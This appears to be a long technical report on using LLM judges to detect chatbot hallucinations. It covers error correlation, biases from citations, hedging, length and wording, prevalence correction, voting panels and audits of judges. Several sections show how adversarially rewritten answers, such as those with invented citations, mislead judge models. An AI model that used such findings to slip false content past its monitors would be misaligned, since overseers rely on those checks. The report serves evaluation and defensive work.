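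false agreement = e₁ × e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. The correlation r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the models have the same error rate and always err together. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or about 9.8%.

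Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families. They mainly used two kinds of probe (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) rather than prompted verdicts.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, first kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first kind of probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation, second kind of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
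| False agreement, second kind of probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how many false claims both models accepted. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest depends on how accurate the two models are. Some of the models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with the second probe was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs.

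These figures come from probes, so they may not carry over exactly to prompted judges. Gorbett and colleagues also tested the models' own yes/no answers, adjusted to accept as many claims as the first kind of probe. The correlation between errors was similar, but false agreement was higher, at 13.3% instead of 9.1%. They did not report the family comparison for those answers. The models also judged fixed claims, whereas a judge may share more errors with a model whose text it is checking.

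False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across combinations of models and datasets, so the family averages don't reliably indicate the rate for a particular pair. Users can detect some false agreement without labels by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the policy allows 60 days" and "the policy does not allow 60 days". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. This check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

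### What another family can buy

The formula gives a rough estimate of what the shop could gain by changing its judge. Suppose the bot's model would accept 20% of false claims about the policy. The table shows how many of those claims the judge would also accept, based on the correlations from the first kind of probe.

| Judge | Judge's error rate on false claims | Correlation | Share of the bot's errors that the judge accepts |
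|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 49% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 41% |
| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 48% |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 41% |

In this example, switching to a judge from a different model family helps about as much as reducing the judge's error rate from 20% to 15%. If the new judge is five points less accurate, nearly all of the gain disappears. Even the best judges in the table accept twice as many of the bot's errors as they would if their own errors were unrelated to the bot's. Escalating to another judge has the same limit, even if that judge comes from another company.

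Using an unrelated judge matters more when the aim is to rank models, because a bonus of two or three points for a related model can decide a close contest, and a company that judges its own model has a conflict of interest. If every available judge is related to one of the competitors, using several judges from different companies, as FACTS Grounding did, spreads the bias among them.

For the shop, a judge's preference of a few points for its own model family matters less than whether it catches the bot's actual mistakes. Staff could collect replies they know are wrong, including several that subtly misread the policy, and count how many each candidate judge passes. They should choose the replies without using any candidate judge, since a set built from one judge's flags would leave out the errors that judge misses. If every judge passes a reply that says "post within 30 days", the shop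 could rewrite the policy to say that posting the shoes on day 30 is too late.

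## Effects of style, length, order and wording

A judge may also react to how a reply is written. The shop's policy allows 30 days, so the judge should flag the bot's reply whether it says "You have 60 days", "I'm not certain, but I think you have 60 days" or "Our 2025 customer charter guarantees 60 days".

Most studies of such biases have a judge choose the better of two answers. The best-known bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, cannot affect a judge that sees only one reply, but it can occur when a judge compares two pieces of evidence. *SciTrue* (2026) gave Claude Opus two sets of evidence for a scientific claim and had it choose the one that supported the claim. Claude Opus appeared to be right 97% of the time, but reversing the order revealed a bias of about 15 points towards the first set. Asking in both orders and accepting only matching answers would deal with this,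 but it doubles the number of calls.

### Hedged and confident answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how style affects judgments of single answers, which makes it more relevant to hallucination checks than most studies of style. It used 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had marked right or wrong. GPT-4o reworded the answers to sound uncertain or confident without changing the facts, and people corrected the rewrites. Judges then compared each version with a reference answer. The table shows how many of GPT-4's correct answers the judges accepted.

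| Judge | Neutral | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

Confident wording made little difference, but hedging made GPT-4o much stricter. It caught more of the wrong answers when they were hedged (88.6% against 82.1%), but it also rejected more of the correct ones, so its balanced accuracy fell from 87% to 81%. People's accuracy hardly changed, at 87.3% on neutral answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

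Some of the hedges may have changed more than the tone. A judge might reasonably read an answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" as a refusal and mark it as no answer. The judge models are also old. If newer ones behave the same way, the shop would get more false alarms on cautious replies but would be no more likely to miss false promises.

### Citations, tone and formatting

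*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges, but on pairs of answers. For each question, a language model rewrote the wrong answer to look more convincing and the right one to look less so. In one pair, the wrong answer cited an invented 2021 paper as proof that phones die if charged past 100%, while the right answer said only that nothing in particular happens.

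There were 500 pairs for each style. The table shows how often the judge chose the right answer.

| Judge | Style of the wrong answer | Ordinary prompt | With a warning | With self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Invented citations | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Confident tone | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Polished formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
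| gpt-oss-120b | Invented citations | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Confident tone | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Polished formatting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Invented citations | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Confident tone | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Polished formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

The study did not test the same pairs in a neutral style, so these figures do not directly measure the size of each effect. But the pairs with invented citations and the pairs with a confident tone came from the same collection of questions about common misconceptions, and judges scored 20 to 42 points lower on the pairs with citations than on those with a confident tone. Invented citations therefore probably do lower judges' accuracy. Confident tone and formatting can have lowered Claude's accuracy by at most 3 points, since it was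 right on at least 97% of those pairs.

The warning was an instruction to ignore the bias, which it named. It adds roughly 100 tokens to the prompt, or about 20 cents per 1,000 checks at gpt-6-sol's price. Self-review adds two calls, one in which the judge examines its verdict for signs of the bias and one in which it decides again. If each call cost as much as a gpt-6-sol check against a source, the total would rise from $4.10 to $12.30 per 1,000 checks, not counting the written critique. A discount for repeated text would reduce this.

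For citations, the warning was cheaper than self-review and worked better. It corrected 62 of the 106 pairs that Claude first got wrong, while self-review corrected 28. In one pair that self-review failed to correct, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. Claude's review identified the paper as fraudulent but reported no bias in its choice of the false answer, because that answer addressed the question more directly. Self-review did better on formatting, where the warning slightly lowered accuracy for all three judges.

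These judges had no source to check against. In a faithfulness check, an invented citation is an unsupported claim, so a reply that cites an invented "2025 customer charter" gives the judge a second reason to flag it. The results apply better to factuality checks that rely on the judge's stored knowledge, although even in those checks the judge usually sees only one answer.

### Elaborate answers and length

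Li and colleagues also used pairs to test style. Each of their 500 requests came with a better and a worse answer, both written in three styles from plain to elaborate. When the two answers had the same style, GPT-6 chose the better one 91.8% of the time and the decision model JEV did so 85.4% of the time. When the worse answer was the more elaborate one, GPT-6's accuracy fell by 1.7 points and JEV's by 8.8.

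Some of JEV's additional errors came with high confidence, so escalating only the verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would have missed them. Among verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9, the error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate one and 7.9% when the worse answer was.

Length alone does not seem to explain JEV's weakness. When the two answers in a JudgeBench pair clearly differed in length, JEV chose the longer one 46% of the time, and the longer one was correct half the time. On HaluEval's short answers, which judges check one at a time, JEV trailed GPT-6 by 1.7 points on the shortest third of inputs and by 1.2 points on the longest third. This comparison would miss a length effect that was equally strong in both judges, and nearly all the answers were under 20 words. Long replies can also be harder to judge because they contain more claims to check, even if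 the judge has no bias towards length.

### A search for unlisted biases

All these studies began with a bias that researchers already suspected. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for others:

1. A large "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to exploit a known bias, starting from a list of seven.
2. The judge chooses an answer and explains its choice.
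3. When the judge chooses wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further.
4. The teacher looks for new biases in these explanations and merges similar ones.
5. The teacher rewrites a separate set of wrong answers to exploit each candidate bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list for the next round.

In up to four rounds, the search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. Rewriting answers to exploit these biases raised the error rate by 6.9 points on average. One bias was a preference for new or unusual information. Another was a preference for answers that use the source's exact words, even when a paraphrase is equally good. This second bias could matter in faithfulness checks, because ChatGPT passed unfaithful summaries in 2023, apparently for a similar reason.

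The number of biases is uncertain because any increase in the error rate was enough to confirm one, so harmless ones could be confirmed by chance. Length may also explain more than Lai and colleagues suggest. On a second set of pairs, the rewrites raised the error rates of two models by about 21 points on average, but by only 2.2 points once the rewritten answers were cut to their original length. Lai and colleagues conclude that length was not the main cause because some increase remained. But the cuts removed about nine tenths of the increase, either because the answers were shorter or because the misleading text was gone.

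The study also includes a harder benchmark of 1,178 rewritten pairs, on which GPT-4o chose wrongly 74.7% of the time. The benchmark contains only pairs that had fooled another model in both orders, so this figure is weak evidence of how GPT-4o judges ordinary replies. Because the whole study used pairs, it suggests which biases might affect hallucination checks but doesn't measure their effects there.

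### The place of the evidence

The order of the material in a judge's prompt can matter even when the judge checks only one reply. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) placed the evidence for a claim at different points in a long prompt and filled the rest with text about llamas. Five open models had to decide whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. The table shows results for three of the models on claims about Wikipedia content. The last three columns give the lowest accuracy across prompts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

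| Model | No evidence | Evidence alone | Evidence at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 82% | 69% | 52% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 82% | 80% | 76% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 83% | 71% | 79% |

Evidence in the middle was usually the least useful, and Qwen2.5 did worse with evidence there than with none. Qwen3 32B did worst when the evidence came last, so the best position depends on the model. Stronger judges may be less affected, since Kumar and colleagues' judges lost little accuracy when irrelevant documents surrounded the source. Sending only the relevant section of a long policy avoids most of the problem.

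The order of passages may matter when they conflict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) estimated how much each passage contributed to a model's answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first passage accounted for 35% to 59%, depending on the type of conflict, and the second for 18% to 29%. The first passage still contributed the most after the researchers shuffled them, so position mattered, not just content. The model was small and not checking for hallucinations, but a shop that sends its judge both an old and a new policy should try both orders.

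There is less evidence about the order of the claims in a response. Cherif shuffled the claims as a precaution. Checking each claim in a separate call removes any effect of order, but it costs more and barely changed GPT-4's accuracy in Tang and colleagues' test.

### The wording of the instructions

An LLM judge may give different verdicts when the same instruction is worded differently. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this by having 25 judges label 250 statements true or false. One pair of prompts was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

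Some judges change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the study subtracted this noise:

effect of wording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two runs of one wording

| Judge | Same wording twice | Two wordings | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% | −1.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% | −3.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 95.2% | −4.8 points |
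| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% | −11.4 points |
| Magistral Small | 94.4% | 80.4% | −14.0 points |

The average effect was −5.7 points. It was −18.1 points when judges instead rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, which is a reason to prefer yes/no verdicts to ratings. The method measures consistency, so a judge that gave the same wrong answer to both prompts would get a perfect score. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions meant the same thing. The judges also had no evidence, which might have made their verdicts more stable.

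Li and colleagues found an effect of similar size with JEV. It gave the same verdict every time they repeated a request, but rewording the criteria changed four of 48 verdicts. Only a third of the 48 were hallucination checks. Rewording may have more effect on choices between two answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the prompt changed which answer the judge usually preferred in five of 20 cases, though the test used only ten questions and two judges. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that even the order and labels of the scoring levels could shift quality scores.

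*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested how the length of instructions affects judges that check trivia answers against a reference, using prompts of 45 to 301 tokens. With longer instructions, weaker judges agreed less with people, while the strongest judges, such as GPT-4 Turbo, changed little.

Slanted wording can also affect the search for evidence before the judge sees a claim. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), biased prompts changed about half the documents retrieved but shifted the final verdicts by no more than 4%.

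### Leaning towards one verdict

A judge may also favour one verdict whatever the style of the reply. Thakur and colleagues described this with two numbers. The judge applies the criterion correctly with probability *c*. Otherwise, it answers "correct" with probability *p*, whether or not the answer is right. In terms of hallucination checks,

miss rate = (1 − *c*) × *p*

false-alarm rate = (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)

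Adding the two gives *c* = 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate, the multiplier that Collot and colleagues use to compare models. The lean is *p* = miss rate / (miss rate + false-alarm rate). A value above 50% means the judge leans towards passing.

Thakur and colleagues list values for eight judges, and seven of those judges leaned that way. The first two rows below use their estimates, and the others apply the same formulas to error rates from later studies.

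| Judge | Task | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | *c* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Trivia answers with a reference | 34% | 0.3% | 66% | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Trivia answers with a reference | 9% | 4% | 87% | 69% |
| GPT-6 | HaluEval's short answers | 20% | 3% | 77% | 88% |
| Decider | Conflicts with a source | 32% | 3% | 65% | 91% |
| gpt-6-sol | Conflicts with a source | 6% | 29% | 65% | 17% |

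The last two judges have the same *c* but lean in opposite directions. The lean also depends on the task. When gpt-6-sol checked step-by-step reasoning, it had far more missed errors than false alarms. In *When Citations Mislead?*, judges accepted 97.8% of supported legal claims but also 15.4% of claims with no support in the decision, which gives a *p* of about 88%. These results don't fit a simple shift from lenient old judges to strict new ones.

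The model has two parameters, so it can always fit two error rates, and its fit is not evidence that a judge really guesses "correct" when in doubt. Wrong labels can also make a judge look biased toward one verdict, and they probably exaggerate both GPT-6's leniency on HaluEval and gpt-6-sol's strictness on RAGTruth. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, reviewers found that six of the nine apparent misses they checked were genuine, but they found no genuine false alarms.

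Without reliable labels, it is hard to tell whether a judge that flags more errors is more accurate or just stricter. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, had five judges check feedback from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. One commercial judge raised hallucination flags that none of the other four shared. No dental hygiene expert had graded the feedback, so the study could not establish whether those flags were false alarms or errors that the other judges missed.

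## False alarms, corrected rates and checks on the judge

False alarms do the most damage when hallucinations are rare, because almost every reply is then sound and open to a false alarm. Suppose 5% of the shop's replies contain a hallucination and gpt-6-sol checks 1,000 of them. In Liu and colleagues' test on conflicts with a source, this judge missed 5.9% of the hallucinated responses and falsely flagged 28.8% of the sound ones. At those rates, the shop would get these results:

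| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 47 | 3 | 50 |
| Sound | 274 | 676 | 950 |
| Total | 321 | 679 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 32% of the replies, but only 47 of the 321 flags (about 15%) are right. It is far more reliable when it passes a reply, since only three of the 679 it passes contain a hallucination. If the shop blocked every flagged reply, it would hold back 274 good replies to stop 47 bad ones.

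A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right, changes with the prevalence of hallucinations even when both error rates stay the same. The table compares gpt-6-sol with the Decider, which missed 31.5% of the hallucinations in the same test and falsely flagged 3.2% of the sound responses.

| Prevalence | gpt-6-sol flags | Of these, right | Decider flags | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
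| 1% | 29% | 3% | 4% | 18% |
| 5% | 32% | 15% | 6% | 53% |
| 20% | 42% | 45% | 16% | 84% |
| 50% | 61% | 77% | 36% | 96% |

In that test, 64% of gpt-6-sol's flags were right, partly because about 35% of the responses counted as hallucinated. Its precision would be much lower on a shop's own bot. The Decider would waste less staff time on false alarms, but it would miss about 16 of the 50 hallucinations.

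### Working back to the true rate

If the shop reported the judge's flags as the bot's hallucination rate, it would report 32% instead of 5%. It can correct this figure if it knows the judge's two error rates. The flags consist of caught hallucinations and false alarms:

flagged share = prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

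flagged share = false-alarm rate + prevalence × (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate),

and solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate).

For the shop, this is (0.3207 − 0.288) / (1 − 0.059 − 0.288) = 0.0327 / 0.653, or 5%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The correction's divisor is the multiplier that Collot and colleagues use to compare judges. If this divisor is close to zero, the judge flags hallucinated and sound replies about equally often, and no correction can recover the true rate.

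The uncorrected share can also be too low. It equals the true prevalence only when the prevalence is

false-alarm rate / (false-alarm rate + miss rate),

which is 83% for gpt-6-sol and 9% for the Decider. Below that point the judge overstates the rate, and above it the judge understates it. gpt-6-sol would therefore overstate the rate for almost any bot in use, while the Decider would report 16% for a bot that hallucinated in 20% of its replies.

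### Error rates from other material

The correction works only if the two error rates hold for the shop's own replies. Suppose gpt-6-sol's false-alarm rate on those replies is 20%. It would flag 23.7% of them, less than the 28.8% the formula subtracts, so the estimated prevalence would be −7.8%. If the false-alarm rate were 33%, the estimate would be 11%, more than twice the true figure. At this prevalence, each percentage point of error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate by about one and a half points. The 28.8% figure is also doubtful, because RAGTruth's annotators seem to have overlooked many errors.

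Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased even if hallucinations are more or less common in the labelled set than in the live replies, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both. This matters because a team usually has to add extra hallucinations to the labelled set to measure the miss rate.

Some other corrections lack this advantage. One measures how far the judge's flagged share exceeds the true share in the labelled set, then subtracts that excess from the share it flags in live replies. If half the labelled replies contained hallucinations, gpt-6-sol would flag 61.5% of the labelled set, an excess of 11.5 points. Subtracting 11.5 points from the 32.1% of live replies that it flags would leave 20.6%, four times the true rate.

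Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that the judge has equal error rates on both sets, noting that teams commonly use the same judge and prompt for both. Equal rates are harder to ensure than they suggest, because one set may contain subtler conflicts than the other. gpt-6-sol was more likely to miss a subtle conflict than an evident one, so a labelled set full of evident conflicts would make its miss rate look too low.

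### What 200 labels can support

The labelled sample adds its own uncertainty. Suppose the shop has unlimited verdicts from the judge, and staff label 100 hallucinated and 100 sound replies. The variance of the corrected estimate is then approximately

[(1 − *P*)² × *F*(1 − *F*) / *s* + *P*² × *M*(1 − *M*) / *h*] / (1 − *M* − *F*)²,

where *P* is the prevalence, *F* the false-alarm rate, *M* the miss rate, and *s* and *h* the numbers of sound and hallucinated replies in the labelled sample. With gpt-6-sol's rates, the margin of error is 13 points either way, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 18%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which the staff measured on only 100 sound replies.

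Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with perhaps ten items of each kind, to decide how to divide the rest of the labelling. Their rule would put about 165 of the shop's 200 labels on sound replies and reduce the margin to 10 points. They also mention a case in which about 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide, but the corrected estimate there is exactly zero, and the procedure cuts off the large part of the interval that falls below zero.

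The corrected intervals seem trustworthy when the assumptions hold. In 10,000 simulations for each of 21 true rates, the corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval calculated from the raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few of the true rates.

This shop, however, would do better to ignore the judge. If staff labelled 200 random replies and counted the hallucinations, the margin of error would be only 3 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for its corrected estimate to beat human labelling alone. A judge that is equally accurate on hallucinated and sound items needs an accuracy of about 85% when prevalence is 50%, but about 96% when it is 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on choices between chatbot answers met their condition, although GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier set.

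The judge can still help by deciding which replies people read. Suppose staff label 100 random flagged replies and 100 random passed replies from the same month. The shop can then calculate

prevalence = flagged share × hallucinated share of flagged replies + passed share × hallucinated share of passed replies.

With the shop's figures, this is 0.321 × 0.147 + 0.679 × 0.004, or 5%, with a margin of roughly 2.4 points. The margin is approximate because 100 passed replies would usually contain no hallucinations. The shop would also need new labels whenever the bot's hallucination rate changed.

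*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make better use of a small labelled set. The method searches for the prevalence, catch rate and false-alarm rate that together best fit the labelled items and the judge's verdicts on a much larger set of unlabelled items. It restricts the judge's two rates to ranges based on the labelled items. For example, if the judge caught 18 of 20 labelled hallucinations, the method would consider only catch rates between about 78% and 94%.

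This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, and helped most when labels were scarce. A 30% reduction makes the typical error about a sixth smaller, so even in the best case the shop's 10-point margin would fall only to about 8 points. The method can also introduce bias. By default, each range has a 75% chance of containing the true rate, and the estimate becomes less accurate when the true rate falls outside the range.

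### Too many flags at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, had so many false alarms that its analysts could not concentrate on real failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the company's 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure. Most monitor student safety, tone, teaching value or output quality. Only a few concern hallucinations, and the two most relevant check for false facts and unsupported claims.

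Over six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks. When a second model re-examined these failures, it did not confirm 94% of them. The team then made three changes:

- Most judges became panels, which run one model up to five times with the same instructions and flag an output only if every run does.
- The team chose a model for each judge separately, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4.
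- Softer instructions reserved a flag for clear failures. Some judges had to pass anything debatable, some had to ignore a failure that did not dominate the response, and some had to assess the whole response instead of flagging it for any one item on a checklist.

The team tested the judges on 2,482 synthetic cases. Before the changes, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct. Afterwards they raised 88, of which 43 were correct, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. They also caught all 570 severe failures the team planted, whereas one judge had previously caught only 73% of its share.

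These results provide little evidence about hallucinations. At least 30 of the 43 correct flags were for responses that broke off or had a faulty structure. The judge for false facts went from about 48 flags to one, and the judge for unsupported claims went from 103 to none. Nobody labelled the cases that the judges passed, so the judges may also have stopped catching ordinary hallucinations.

The team deliberately made the planted failures blatant and kept only those that people and several LLM judges agreed on. Catching them is good evidence that the softer instructions did not disable the judges, but not that the judges catch subtle errors. Some judges were also tested on very few cases, and a judge that catches all 12 of its planted failures could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

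The rise in precision is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The team checked the 88 later flags by hand, but checked the 4,002 earlier ones with both fixed rules and human judgment. It also chose the final settings using the same 2,482 cases it reported results on.

Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, but their records suggest that the new instructions helped most. The shop should be careful about copying those instructions, because a judge told to flag only failures that dominate the response would pass a long, accurate reply with one wrong deadline. MagicSchool did not use that rule for its judges of false facts and unsupported claims.

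### Panels and voting rules

If three runs of gpt-6-sol were independent, all three would flag a sound reply 2.4% of the time (0.288³) and a hallucinated reply 83% of the time (0.941³). Requiring all three to flag a reply would therefore remove most false alarms, but it would miss about 17% of hallucinations instead of 6%. The software could stop as soon as one run passed the reply, so if 5% of replies were hallucinated, it would need about 1.4 calls per reply and the cost would rise by less than half.

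Repeated runs of one model are not independent, because a misreading in the first run is likely to occur again in the second. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict 99% of the time when they repeated a prompt. The table shows how much this dependence matters at a prevalence of 5%.

| | False-alarm rate | Hallucinations caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
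| One run | 28.8% | 94% | 15% |
| Three independent runs | 2.4% | 83% | 65% |
| Three runs that remove 40% of false alarms | 17.3% | At most 94% | At most 22% |
| Three runs, with any two agreeing 99% of the time | About 28% | About 93% | 15% |

When MagicSchool changed only the panel size, from one run to three, flags fell by about 40% on average for three of the judges, including the one for false facts. Independent runs would have removed 92% of gpt-6-sol's false alarms.

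Different models should make less similar errors than repeated runs of one model, although models from different companies still share many errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) provide some indirect evidence. They compared ten models on rating the sentiment or toxicity of sentences and on marking 600 answers to difficult exam questions against a verified answer. Neither task involved checking a reply against a source document.

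The judges were right about the exam answers 96.5% of the time on average, but they made different kinds of errors. The share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. More detailed prompts lowered this share by 29 points, while reducing the models' reasoning effort made no difference. Across both tasks, results varied more with the choice of model than with any other design choice.

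The study cannot show how often the models share errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on it, so an error that nearly every judge made would count as correct. As direct evidence on mixed panels, they cite 2024 work by Verga and colleagues, in which a panel of smaller, more diverse models agreed with people more closely than a single judge did, and cost less.

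A mixed panel also needs a suitable voting rule. If the shop required both gpt-6-sol and the Decider to flag a reply, the panel could catch at most 68.5% of conflicts with the source, because the Decider catches no more than that. If either flag were enough, the panel would catch at least 94% but raise at least as many false alarms as gpt-6-sol alone.

When judges are lenient, even a minority of objections can be informative. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes a test of 14 models as judges of AI-written feedback on faulty computer programs. Majority voting reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%, and a statistical correction based on about 200 hours of human labelling reduced it to 1.2%. Majority voting was also sensitive to missing or malformed verdicts,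 which made up nearly a tenth of the total.

Adding judges that repeat one another can make a panel look more certain without making it more accurate. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) therefore recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

### Google's three-part audit

Few researchers check their judges against people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge had explicitly done so. In October 2026, Google published a method for auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises in three parts:

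1. Run the judge several times on the same outputs and measure how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest that the instructions are ambiguous.
2. Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
3. Use several judges. Either each one assesses a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, or at least two different models assess the same output.

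The first and third parts can reveal an unreliable judge, but not a mistake that every run or every model repeats.

The comparison with human experts is the most informative part, but a chance-corrected score such as Cohen's kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are. If 5% of replies contained a hallucination, gpt-6-sol would agree with perfect human labels on 72% of replies and have a kappa of 0.18. If 50% did, its kappa would be 0.65 with the same error rates. A judge that passes everything would have a kappa of zero, so kappa is useful for detecting such a judge, but the shop also needs the miss rate and false-alarm rate to predict what will happen in use.

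### Validating a judge for one use

The shop should decide what it will use the verdicts for before it chooses a judge. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges that measure AI performance on occupational tasks, recommends this. A judge that blocks individual replies needs low error rates. For a monthly estimate of the bot's hallucination rate, a less accurate judge may be enough if its error rates are stable and well measured.

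The labelled items should come from the intended use. If 5% of replies contain hallucinations, staff would have to read about 2,000 random replies to find 100 hallucinations, which would take 56 hours at 100 seconds each. They could save time by adding bad replies from customer complaints or planting errors in good ones. But planted errors are often easier to catch, so the shop should report the results for them separately. The set must also include replies that the judge passed.

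The shop should also measure the miss rate for each type of error, because a low overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the labelled set contains 80 replies with a wrong number and 20 that leave out a policy condition. If the judge catches every wrong number but misses half the missing conditions, its overall miss rate is only 10%. The shop should also break down false alarms, for example by whether the judge objected to a paraphrase, a greeting or common knowledge.

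The team should set aside some of the labelled replies while it adjusts the prompt. Once it has fixed the prompt, model version, reasoning setting, threshold and rule for unreadable output, it can measure the error rates on those replies. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* recommends this separation whenever a team tunes a judge or repeatedly inspects its results. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool for testing judges, but the shop still has to decide what counts as a hallucination in its own replies.

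Any later change to the judge requires another check. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge's model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, and the team had to investigate before concluding that the outputs had not become worse. Running the old and new versions on the same labelled replies would have shown whether the drop came from the judge or the outputs. The shop should also recheck the judge if it changes the bot or the policy, because the judge's error rates may differ on the new replies.

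Regular checks can detect unannounced changes. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of a Netflix blog post, describes a judge that checks AI-written explanations of why a viewer might like a title. People regrade about 300 items each week. If the judge's verdicts drift from theirs, the team tunes it again, and a person must approve any change to its criteria. Netflix also checks whether the judge rejected an explanation for the right reason by comparing its reasoning with what human graders wrote.

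If the shop labeled 300 random replies a week, about 15 would be hallucinations and 285 would be sound. The sound replies would be enough to measure gpt-6-sol's false-alarm rate to within about 5 points. But with only 15 hallucinations, one more miss would raise the measured miss rate by nearly 7 points, so the shop would have to combine several weeks of labels to detect a moderate change in the number of false promises that reach its customers.
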